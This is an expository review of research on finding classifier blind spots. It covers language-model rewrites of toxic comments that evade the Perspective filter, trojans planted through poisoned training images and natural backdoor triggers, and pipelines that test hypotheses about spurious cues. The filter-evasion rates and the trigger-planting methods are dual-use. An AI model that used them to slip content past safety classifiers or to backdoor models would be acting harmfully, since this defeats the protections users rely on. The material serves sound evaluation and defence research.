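The best joint rates are about 5%, or about 20 attempts per useful find. Averaged over the five kinds, Discover-Adapt's rate is 3.2%, or about 31 attempts per useful find, and Polyjuice's is 1.8%, or about 56. Lal and colleagues write that WordNet fooled the classifier less than 10% of the time, but in their results this is true only for identity attacks. Discover-Adapt's success rates and standard deviations are identical for identity attacks and threats, so one set may be a copying error.

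For identity attacks, the researchers also tested simpler ways of using PaLM 2. When asked to rewrite a comment so that a filter would miss the toxicity, PaLM 2 fooled Perspective 48.2% of the time, with a joint rate of 2.4%. When first asked to explain why the comment was toxic, it succeeded 57.2% of the time, but the joint rate fell to zero. The explanation kept PaLM 2 close to the toxicity already in the comment, a weakness one would expect from abstraction without extrapolation. These success rates are accurate only if every rewritten comment is still toxic. The joint rate depends less on this assumption, because a comment that contains a threat or an identity attack is toxic almost by definition.

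In all fifteen cells of the table, the joint rate is lower than the product of the other two rates. With obscenity held back, for example, 32.4% of Discover-Adapt's comments fooled Perspective and 17.6% were of the new kind. If the two were independent, 5.7% would have done both, but only 1.2% did. Adding obscenity to a comment probably makes it easier to catch, so a method can't reach a high joint rate just by improving at each half separately.

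The experiment also tests novelty less strictly than its name suggests. The held-back kind is absent from the seeds, but Lal and colleagues did not retrain Perspective without it, so it may not be new to the classifier. It is not new to PaLM 2, whose list of subtypes begins with "threat". About half of the entries in that list are prejudices against some group, which may be why Discover-Adapt reached identity attacks more often than any other kind.

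### Can the judge recognise a new kind?

The joint rate depends on PaLM 2's yes-or-no answers. Lal and colleagues compared these answers with the crowdworkers' labels on balanced samples, in which half the comments were of the kind being tested. PaLM 2 was right 76% of the time for insults, 79% for threats, 84% for identity attacks, 85% for obscenity and 86% for sexually explicit content. They consider this accuracy good enough to rely on, but the error rate is high for measuring events that occur 5% of the time or less.

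WordNet swaps words for synonyms, which should almost never turn a comment that isn't a threat into one. Yet PaLM 2 found threats in 18% of WordNet's output, though crowdworkers had found none in the seeds. If PaLM 2's errors on the balanced sample were split equally between false positives and false negatives, it would find threats in 21% of comments without any. The same calculation gives 24% for insults and 14% for sexually explicit content, compared with observed rates of 24% and 16%. So most of WordNet's apparent novelty could be judging errors, or toxicity in the seeds that the crowdworkers had missed. On average, WordNet's output scored higher for novelty (20%) than Discover-Adapt's (18%), which a language model wrote to be novel.

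False alarms are probably less common among comments that fool Perspective, since these tend to look milder. PaLM 2 assigned only 5 to 14% of Polyjuice's comments to the held-back kinds. But if a method fools Perspective 44% of the time, a 5% false-alarm rate would give it a joint rate of about 2% even with no real finds. The researchers scored samples of 50 comments, so a joint rate of 5% amounts to two or three comments per sample, few enough for a person to have read them all. Running the judge on the unaltered seeds would also have shown how often it assigned comments to the held-back kind when the crowdworkers had not.

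A stronger language model would probably raise the joint rate. Lal and colleagues describe two common failures of Discover-Adapt, in which PaLM 2 either only paraphrased the seed or ignored a subtype that didn't fit it well. Both are failures to follow instructions, something newer models do much better. If, for illustration, 80% of the rewrites belonged to the held-back kind and 30% of those fooled Perspective, the joint rate would be 24%, or about four attempts per find. But a newer model might refuse the task. A model that can write any familiar kind of toxic comment on request would also make the test too easy, because the five kinds are standard categories. The test would then need a kind of toxicity that isn't on anyone's list, which is much harder to arrange.

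### Labelling groups with fewer questions

People's labels avoid some of the judge's errors, but they are expensive. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels needed to recover a known slice of toxic-comment data. Their slices include comments that mention women or Christians, and comments to which readers reacted with "disagree" or "sad". A person first labels a few comments as inside or outside a slice, and a small classifier learns to tell the two groups apart using the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The program then picks the comment the classifier is least certain about for the person to label, retrains the classifier with that label, and repeats.

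For "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels (2%). A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (about 8%) when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Choosing uncertain comments to label worked better than choosing at random. The program learned slices about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, probably because those comments share vocabulary. In the same simple set-up, "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

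The 85.8% is the highest test accuracy that Zhang and colleagues observed, so it may include some luck. They also don't report the accuracy of giving every comment the more common answer, which would be 80% if 80% of the comments lay outside the slice. The figure measures how accurately comments were identified as inside or outside the slice, and the experiment did not measure whether a toxicity classifier makes more errors on the comments inside it. The person must be able to recognise the slice from the start, so the method can extend a hypothesis to thousands of comments with little effort, but it doesn't produce the hypothesis.

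### Planted faults in image classifiers

When researchers plant a fault, they know its cause and location, so they can test whether someone identifies it correctly. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each fault is a trojan, meaning that a specific trigger in the image produces a specific wrong label. They changed a small share of the training images to match the triggers and labels, then trained the classifier further on the modified dataset.

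| Type of trigger | Example | Training images altered per fault | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Strawberry on a red wolf gives "goose" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The natural objects are the closest to ordinary blind spots, because the researchers only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object.

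They then ran nine tools that generate or select images to elicit the wrong label. Some are automated attacks. An adversarial patch program, for example, starts with random pixels and adjusts them until pasting the patch into photographs makes the classifier give the target label. The resulting patches are often hard to describe. Robust feature-level attacks instead adjust the internal state of an image generator, so that the patch is more likely to look like an object. A third tool, SNAFUE, makes such patches and then searches natural images for those that the target classifier represents most similarly, which replaces an obscure patch with a picture that a person can name. It pastes these pictures into photographs and keeps the ones that fool the classifier best.

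To see whether the images helped, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people. Each person saw the output of one tool, or of all nine together, and picked each trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The robust feature-level attacks, SNAFUE, and one tool that synthesises an image to maximise the target class's score did best. TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers, was among the worst. People who saw the output of all nine tools had the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

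No tool revealed the style triggers, even though they worked nearly every time, compared with less than half the time for the natural objects. The strength of a fault therefore does not reliably predict how easily people can name it. A fault that depends on the whole image may be hard to show in a patch, or people may not recognise a texture out of context.

The survey also gave people two advantages that a developer looking for an unknown blind spot lacks. The tools were given the wrong label to target, and the correct hypothesis was always among the options. Casper and colleagues also had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, answer the same questions. It did worse than people, so using it as an automated judge in that test would have underestimated what the tools could reveal.

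*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that removed the list of options. Entrants could use any means to identify four secret faults with natural triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and the SNAFUE entry named one. None of the featured entries solved the problem of style triggers in the main survey.

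One of the two perfect entries, the attack RFLA-Gen2, trains an image generator to make patches. The other, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), starts from hypotheses. A language model lists concepts related to the classes. The program converts each concept's name into a direction in the classifier's activations and calculates how strongly a small move in that direction would raise the score for a given class. A person can rule out concepts that obviously belong to the class and add others to test. The program can thus test a hypothesis stated in words without finding or generating images.

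Both methods with perfect results have a version that compares the faulty classifier with a clean one. For TextCAVs, this version ranks concepts by how much more the faulty classifier responds to them. The comparison removes most of the classifier's normal associations, such as water with fish, and leaves the planted one near the top. A developer looking for natural blind spots has no clean copy, so success in the competition may not carry over to that search.

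### Agents that name the fault themselves

Language models can now run this kind of investigation without a person. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognisers with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives its full score only when the background is a beach. In each recogniser, a second model checks for the attribute and lowers the score when it is missing.

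The agent, SAIA, uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and writes down a conclusion. It then tests that conclusion on new images, some with the attribute and some without. If the two groups' scores don't differ clearly, it looks for what the surprising images have in common and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one run it concluded that a teddy-bear detector depended on educational settings. Among the new images, the highest scores came from bears that a child was touching or holding, so the agent changed its hypothesis.

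SAIA's descriptions predicted the recognisers' scores better than those of agents that stopped at their first conclusion. But when a separate language model compared the descriptions with the true dependency, it chose SAIA's only about 60% of the time for strong dependencies, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA did worse on dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the assumptions SAIA's language model makes about what is likely limit the hypotheses it generates.

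In a small extra test, each recogniser had two planted attributes. When a recogniser required both attributes, SAIA named both in four of five cases. When either was enough, SAIA named both in only one of five, probably because it stopped once it had found a working explanation. Non-reflective agents never named both. The either-or case is closer to a classifier with several blind spots, because explaining one set of errors does not reveal another.

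*Searching for What Matters* (2026) shows one way to avoid this problem, although it is about finding patterns in tables of data rather than attacking a classifier. Its benchmark has 351 planted hypotheses in 15 simulated datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows. A typical hypothesis is that customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. A proposal counts as correct only if it has the right variables, form, direction and conditions, and gives the size of the effect to within 10%.

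The search agent, HypAgent, first subtracts the part of the outcome that its accepted hypotheses explain. A language model then proposes variables that might explain the remainder Ỹ, and the program scores each variable T by

s(T) = Var(E[Ỹ | bin(T)]) / Var(Ỹ)

To calculate this, it divides the rows into bins by the value of T and measures what share of the remaining variation lies between the bins. The agent checks the best candidate for conditions and for other variables that could explain the pattern, then repeats the process. Subtracting what it has already explained keeps it from finding the same strong effect again. Without that step, duplicates rose by 69%.

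HypAgent recovered 51% of the planted hypotheses, and 47% of its distinct proposals were correct. The strongest competitor overall, the coding agent Claude Code, recovered 39%, and 31% of its proposals were correct. HypAgent missed 172 hypotheses. In 53 of these cases it failed to find the relevant variable. In the other 119, about seven in ten, it found the variable but got the form of the relationship wrong (87 cases), for instance proposing a steady increase where the truth was a threshold, or got the size of the effect wrong (32 cases).

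For a classifier, the equivalent of a wrong form would be blaming all night photographs for errors that occur only in those with wet roads. A person testing the classifier can check this by creating night photographs with dry roads and running the classifier on them. HypAgent could not do this kind of check because it had only the existing rows.

The planted hypotheses may also have been easy for a language model to guess. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidate mechanisms for the benchmark, and the search methods used a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when Sonnet 4.6 couldn't run code on the data, it recovered 33% of the hypotheses, though only 18% of its proposals were correct. A classifier's natural blind spots may not follow any pattern that a language model would guess.

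### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

The best direct evidence comes from *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022). They took 20 types of planted trojan from earlier research and looked for natural equivalents in 56 ordinarily trained models. They found equivalents for most types, and at least one natural fault in every model. In a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label on 94% of test images. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped a film review classifier's label on 90% of test reviews.

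So natural faults can have the same form as planted ones and be just as strong, but tools that find planted faults often miss natural ones. Existing scanners found at most 65 natural faults in the 56 models, while Tao and colleagues' own detectors found 315. A scanner that does well on planted faults may therefore have a recall of 21% or less on natural ones, and the true figure could be lower because Tao and colleagues may have missed some faults too. Their search was also based on the types of fault that earlier researchers had planted, so it could not show how many natural faults have other forms.

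*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, reached a similar conclusion about the overlap. It describes "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass, and reports that some of the programme's methods can help to find and fix them. It also reports that detection methods that work on images often fail on text, and that moving a method to a new domain took significant work. The results of Casper and colleagues may therefore not apply to classifiers of comments or reviews.

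Most of these tests probably make blind spots look easier to find than they are, because the faults are planted. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. The recognisers in Li and colleagues' study are even more artificial, because a separate model imposes the dependency by following a written description, which guarantees that the dependency can be described briefly. A natural blind spot may have no clear boundary or simple name, and it may overlap with others.

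In a more realistic test, one team could look for natural faults that another team has already confirmed, without knowing what they are. Tao and colleagues' 315 faults could serve as a starting set. The test would still measure recall only for faults the first team to search could find, and it would favour tools that search the way that team did.

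## Tests of whether a hypothesis names the real cause

An explanation of a natural failure can fit every known error and still be false, and researchers can't check it against a known cause as they can when they planted the fault themselves. Suppose a film-review classifier labels most sarcastic negative reviews positive. The cause may be words like "brilliant", which sarcastic reviewers often use, rather than the sarcasm itself. If so, the classifier will also fail on a sincere complaint about "a brilliant cast, wasted", and a developer who adds sarcastic reviews to the training data may leave such complaints misclassified.

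Confirming a cause requires tests on the classifier, because the training data alone can't show what it learned. If most training reviews that mention a sequel are negative, a classifier could learn to treat the word "sequel" as evidence of a negative review, or it could ignore the word. Lippmann and colleagues ran no such tests on their hypotheses, which people and GPT-3.5 had written from single attack pairs.

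### From suggested rules to associations

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a pipeline that looks for associations in the data and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. Their main targets were BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. They trained both on MNLI, a large set of textual entailment problems with the same three labels as ANLI (follows, contradicts or neither).

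The pipeline starts from ordinary training examples and uses no attack. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches, without their labels, and suggests recurring superficial patterns. For each pattern, it writes a description and a one-line program that returns true or false for any example. One program returns true if the second text contains "never", "no", "not" or any of 18 other negation words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each program with its description and sends faulty programs back for rewriting. GPT-4o made 625 suggestions from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

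The next stage uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if the property and the label were unrelated. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the second text | 7 | 1 |
| No negation word | 3 | 9 |

Ten of the 20 pairs are contradictions. Eight pairs have a negation word, and seven of those eight are contradictions. There are 125,970 ways to choose which eight pairs have the negation word. In 1,200 of them, exactly seven of the eight are contradictions, and in 45 all eight are. The probability of a result this extreme by chance is 1,245 / 125,970, or about 0.01, and it is 0.02 if we also count equally extreme results in the other direction. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association. Here it is (7 × 9) / (1 × 3) = 21, and a value of 1 would mean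 no association.

With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about ten could reach a probability of 0.02 by chance alone. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted associations that are false. Their method sorts the 516 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the probability is at most 0.05 × k / 516, and accepts every association up to that position. The cut-off was about 0.004, so the invented association, at 0.02, would fail.

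They run this test on 70% of the examples and repeat it on the other 30%. An association has to be significant both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The program then drops rules that are true of nearly every example with the label, merges rules that tend to be true of the same examples, and keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

Repeating the test guards against chance, but a replicated association can still be irrelevant to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran these stages on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers to the same prompts. In one part, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be the better ones, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attribute this to the topics of the questions in that part.

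### Removing the property and watching the classifier

To test whether the classifier uses a property, the pipeline first checks examples in which the property points to the wrong label. For the negation rule, these are pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The rule passes if the classifier labels them as contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation word.

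All ten rules passed this check on both models, so it didn't distinguish between the rules. It also can't rule out other explanations. When two texts share most of their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, a classifier might make mistakes even if it ignored the overlap, because such pairs may be hard to judge.

The pipeline therefore uses counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes that remove the suspected property from an input and leave its true label alone. GPT-4o writes the edit. The rule's own program checks that the property has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited pair without being told what it should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect of an accepted edit is

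Δp = p(label | edited) − p(label | original)

where "label" is the one that goes with the property in the data.

In an invented example, the first text is "The museum opens every day", the second is "The museum never opens on Mondays", and the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.92. GPT-4o then changes the second text to "The museum closes on Mondays", which still contradicts the first, and the probability falls to 0.80, so Δp = 0.80 − 0.92 = −0.12, or −12 percentage points. A rule counts as confirmed if the average Δp is below −3 points and the drop is significant in a paired t-test.

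The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model.

| Property | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average Δp on BERT, in points | Pairs tested | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter text's words shared | Follows | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
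| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Follows | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Second text over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in the second text | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one text | Contradicts | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two texts | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
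| "Is", "was" or similar in the first text, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in the first text, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first text, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where a strong association in the data does not carry over to the classifier. Their evidence for this is thin, and whether the rule holds is better described as unknown. The average drop on BERT was larger than for two of the rules they confirmed, and the rule failed because only 27 pairs were left to test. By their own estimate, a test of that size would detect an effect this big only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it at their significance threshold of 0.01 would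 require roughly 120 pairs.

The nine confirmed rules also overlap, so they are not nine separate causes. Three of them measure shared words in slightly different ways, and every pair that has "no" or "none" in the second text also satisfies the general negation rule. When several rules are true of a pair, GPT-4o tries to remove all the properties at once, so each Δp may include the effects of the others. The researchers accept that each Δp is an upper limit on what its property contributes.

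### Errors from the editing and judging models

An edit that changes the true label can look like evidence for the hypothesis. If GPT-4o turns a contradiction into a pair of unrelated claims, a good classifier should lower its probability for "contradiction", and the pipeline will count the drop as dependence on negation. A human reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 entailment pairs. The label changes in the other five entailment pairs were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". If 10% of edits change the label and the classifier rightly lowers its probability by 50 points on each of them, the average Δp is −5 points even if the suspected property has no effect, which is past the 3-point threshold.

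BERT might be less confident about any new wording, because it saw the original examples in training but not the edited versions. The study has no control edits, which would change as many words but keep the property. In the museum example, a control might be "On Mondays the museum never opens". If that also lowered the probability to 0.80, the word "never" would not explain the drop.

Comparing the two models partly makes up for this. Both were trained on the same originals and tested with the same edits. For the three rules confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's probabilities fell by less than 3 points. Changed labels or unfamiliar wording should have affected RoBERTa too, so they probably don't account for all of BERT's drop. The comparison doesn't provide this evidence for the six rules confirmed on both models.

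A rule's program can also differ from its description. In an edit that Ravuru and Srivastava publish, the original second text says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The program classifies the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot", though any reader would say the sentence still contains one. The drop in BERT's probability is therefore evidence about the 21 words on the program's list, and it would take a broader test to show that BERT relies on negation in general.

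### A property the classifier uses may still be harmless

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on two collections of film reviews, where the rules it found were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". Thirteen of these rules had enough examples to test with edits, but the tests confirmed none of them, with average shifts of only −0.3 and −0.7 points. The researchers had expected this because such words help make a review positive or negative, and they take it as a sign that the pipeline does not confirm every rule it tests.

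That is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes no use of these words. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it must leave or add other criticism, and the longer reviews have room for it, at an average of 231 words. The classifier could rely entirely on words of praise and blame and still give the same output when any one of them is removed. A test that removes a single property will miss a cause whenever another cause is enough to produce the same output. The agent SAIA had the same problem with recognisers that responded to either of two attributes.

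A cue can strongly affect a model's prediction and still be a good reason for the label. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the pipeline confirmed all ten of its rules on both models. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, along with any other suspected properties in the comment, lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. The drop shows that BERT depends heavily on such cues and may miss toxic comments without them, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Someone has to decide whether a cue is relevant to the task by thinking about what the label means.

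The choice of examples is a bigger limitation for finding the causes of errors. The entailment edits started from pairs whose true label was the one associated with the property, such as real contradictions containing a negation word. BERT presumably gets most of these right, so the edits show that negation raises its confidence in correct answers. Concluding that negation causes BERT's mistakes requires a further inference. A direct test would edit pairs that BERT had wrongly called contradictions and count how many it then got right.

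### Retraining as evidence

If a property causes errors, reducing the classifier's dependence on it should reduce the errors. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this with HANS, a set of entailment problems in which the two texts share most of their words. "The judge thanked the lawyer", for example, shares every word with "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it. BERT got 52.4% of HANS right but only 9.5% of the problems like this one, where the second text does not follow, which is strong evidence that it fails on this group.

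Their most successful repair trained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the suspected properties, which made those properties less useful for BERT to learn. It also gave more weight to rare combinations of property and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. In half of the HANS problems, the second text does follow from the first, and BERT's published scores imply that its accuracy on those fell from about 99% to 93%.

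Retraining can reduce errors even when it targets the wrong property, so the gain is weaker evidence about causes than it appears. With a simpler version of the repair, the pipeline's rules raised BERT's score to 63.8%. In a single training run, a plain list of the ten words most closely tied to the labels raised it to 60.5%, about 70% of that gain. A list of single words can't capture how many words two texts share, which is the weakness HANS measures.

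On CivilComments, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of comments divided by label and by the identity mentioned, such as "Muslim" or "female". BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using people's labels for the identities, which this pipeline did not need. The edits contributed little to the gain. Only one rule failed a stricter test on BERT, in which just a single property was removed. The score was 71.8% without that rule and 70.7% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

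One-line programs can't identify what is in a photograph, so researchers testing hypotheses about images need another model to detect whether a property is present.

### Does error rise with the strength of the property?

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about object detectors, which mark each object in a photograph with a box and a label but can miss objects or report ones that aren't there. A language model lists conditions that might cause these errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others drawn from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then answers yes or no to whether each object fits the condition. The program converts the weight this model gives "yes" relative to "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

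Many methods accept a hypothesis if the error rate among matching objects exceeds a threshold. GH-ESD instead tests whether error rises with the score. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5 by score and fits a line to error against score within a sliding window. If the error rate rose from a hypothetical 20% at a score of 0.6 to 50% at 0.9, the slope would be 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. A hypothesis passes if the steepest slope in any window is above 0.2.

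The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and "cars severely hidden by trees" had too few examples to decide. The test takes the steepest of many slopes, which makes it easier for noise to pass, especially since a window may hold only about five objects. But a version of the test that required a strong and statistically significant rank correlation did about as well, so noise probably doesn't explain most of the results.

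To measure success, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar list for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. On average across the 21 kinds of detection failure, 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest for each kind belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best competitor. GH-ESD scored 62% when it used only hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge, and 21% when it used only hypotheses from the image descriptions.

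The benchmark makes it easier for the trend test to reject false hypotheses, though. The researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the listed failures. Errors therefore occur only where a known failure exists, leaving few stray errors that could produce a trend by accident. With a real detector's full set of errors, more false hypotheses would probably pass.

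A rising trend is better evidence than a single error rate, because a random collection of hard images is unlikely to produce one. But it can't separate the effect of a property from the effects of others that increase with it. For example, when a person hides more of a bicycle, fewer of its pixels are visible, and the detector might do equally badly on small, unobstructed bicycles. The score also measures the vision-language model's confidence that the condition holds, which may differ from how strongly it holds.

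### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

A hypothesis that correctly predicts new failures deserves more trust than one that only fits known failures. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a language model tag every image in a dataset with attributes such as the main object's colour and pose, background clutter and image sharpness. Their program then searched for combinations of up to three or four tags on which the model being tested did badly.

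They used two methods to predict error slices that these images did not reveal. The first replaces one tag in a combination known to fail with the most similar alternative. The second asks GPT to propose combinations that should be hard, without giving it any information about the model under test. The table shows how far performance on the predicted combinations fell below each model's overall performance.

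| Prediction method | Image classification | Human pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | 7.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |
| Asking GPT | 18.4% | 27.2% | 18.0% |

The often-cited drop of 64.6% comes from object detection, where performance is measured by how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. Chen and colleagues attribute it to classification models in their introduction, but the drops for classification were 7.6% and 18.4%.

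All six averages are in the predicted direction, including the three for which GPT was given no information about the model, which supports the claim that these groups fail. But the comparison is with overall performance, and rare combinations of tags may be harder than average whatever the tags are. Testing the same number of randomly chosen rare combinations would show how much the predictions add beyond rarity. The averages also don't show how many of the predicted groups failed.

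Groups found by searching need more caution than groups predicted in advance. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, the program reported 1,086 error slices, each with at least ten images and an accuracy at least 20 points below the overall figure. If overall accuracy is 78%, a group of ten images with no special weakness will meet that standard by luck about 5% of the time. A search through thousands of combinations will turn up many groups with no real weakness unless it corrects for the number of tests, as UNMASK does.

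Chen and colleagues also tested whether overlapping groups share a cause. They retrained the classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, a group it had classified correctly half the time. Accuracy on that group rose to 87.5%. It rose by 2 points on failing groups that shared one of the two tags, and fell by 4 points on those that shared neither. These results could mean that the overlapping groups share a cause, such as the classifier mistaking white bears for polar bears, or that the classifier had merely become more likely to answer "teddy bear". Retraining on 20 teddy bears of other colours would help distinguish these explanations.

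### Changing the classifier's own concepts

Editing an image to remove one property may change others, as with text. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids editing the input by using concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate the probability of each item on a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for a photograph of a bird, and then choose a label from those estimates alone. A researcher can overwrite one estimate, leave the rest untouched and see whether the label changes.

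CB-SLICE first scores each concept by how much such changes would affect the predicted label on misclassified images. If ĉ is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, the score is

T = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's original set of label probabilities, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the sets it gives when the concept is switched off or on, and D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The program keeps the highest-scoring concepts, groups the errors by the model's estimates for them, and describes each group by a few of these concepts.

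In Waterbirds, a standard test set, CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that a model had mistaken for water birds and whose size it had wrongly estimated as medium. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Researchers often attribute errors on this test set to the background, because land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. The background may still contribute to the errors in this group, but they seem to require the wrong size estimate as well, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

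When the model gets all the listed concepts right but the label wrong, the fault must lie in the second step, from concepts to label. Konforti and colleagues found groups of such errors where the combination of concepts was rare in training. Ordinary explanations of errors can't distinguish this fault from a failure to recognize a concept. The difference matters for repair, because a recognition failure calls for better recognition of the concept, while a fault in the second step calls for more examples of the combination.

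The method has two weaknesses as a test of causes. First, its score gives little weight to confident mistakes about a concept. If the model is 99% sure that a small bird is medium-sized, the effect of switching that concept off counts for only 1% of its full value, although such a mistake could produce a high-confidence error. Second, the program chooses the concepts that describe a group by how much they affect membership in it, but a concept could define a group well and have little influence on the label. The researchers have the true concepts for every image, so they could instead correct one wrong concept estimate at a time and count how often the label becomes right.

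CB-SLICE recovered known error slices better than its competitors in nearly every comparison, but it had an advantage because its list of concepts included the attributes that defined those slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. For groups that matched no known slice, the researchers judged the explanations only by looking at examples. The explanations apply to the concept bottleneck model, so a developer with an ordinary classifier would have to train such a model on the same data and hope that both fail for the same reasons.

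### Writing the predictions down first

A researcher who sees the results before settling on an explanation can nearly always find one that fits. To prevent this, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) wrote down 83 testable claims, each with a pass mark, before running their experiments. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studies language models that judge the output of other models. The researchers varied what the judge saw and kept the judge and its instructions the same, so they could attribute a difference in its performance to the material it hadn't seen.

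The study's main hypothesis held up well. Under one benchmark's own scoring, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source text that an answer was based on, while a weaker judge with the source scored 0.336. But of the 81 claims that could be tested, only 32 met the study's pass mark. Another 18 went in the predicted direction but fell short, and 31 did not go in the predicted direction. If each claim had two equally likely directions, guessing would have got the direction right for about 40 claims, compared with 50 here.

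The researchers report that most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. In one experiment, they had predicted how four kinds of information would affect the judge. The source text accounted for the whole gain in errors found, but the prediction as a whole failed. If they had written the prediction down only after seeing the results, they could have presented the source text's effect as what the theory implied. However, the researchers, who work for a company, kept their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders have to trust the dates.

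Their results are also relevant to pipelines that use a language model to check edits. UNMASK gives Qwen3-32B both texts of the edited pair, which is enough to judge the label. But it doesn't provide the original pair, so the model can't detect whether an edit has changed more than the suspected property, and no other step checks for this. Giving a second judge the original and edited pairs, and asking it only to list the differences, could catch such edits with little extra compute and without influencing the judgment of the label.

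### Evidence for a failing group and evidence for a cause

A higher error rate on inputs that share a property is enough to show that the classifier fails on that group. BERT's score on HANS, GH-ESD's trends and HiBug2's predicted slices are all evidence of this kind. Such evidence justifies a warning about the group or a rule that sends those inputs to a person, but associations in the training data don't justify either.

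To claim that a property causes a classifier's failures, a researcher has to change that property while holding as much else as possible constant. UNMASK's edits and CB-SLICE's concept changes do this and provide good evidence that a classifier responds to a property. To explain errors, the changes have to be made to inputs the classifier got wrong, and the classifier then has to label them correctly.

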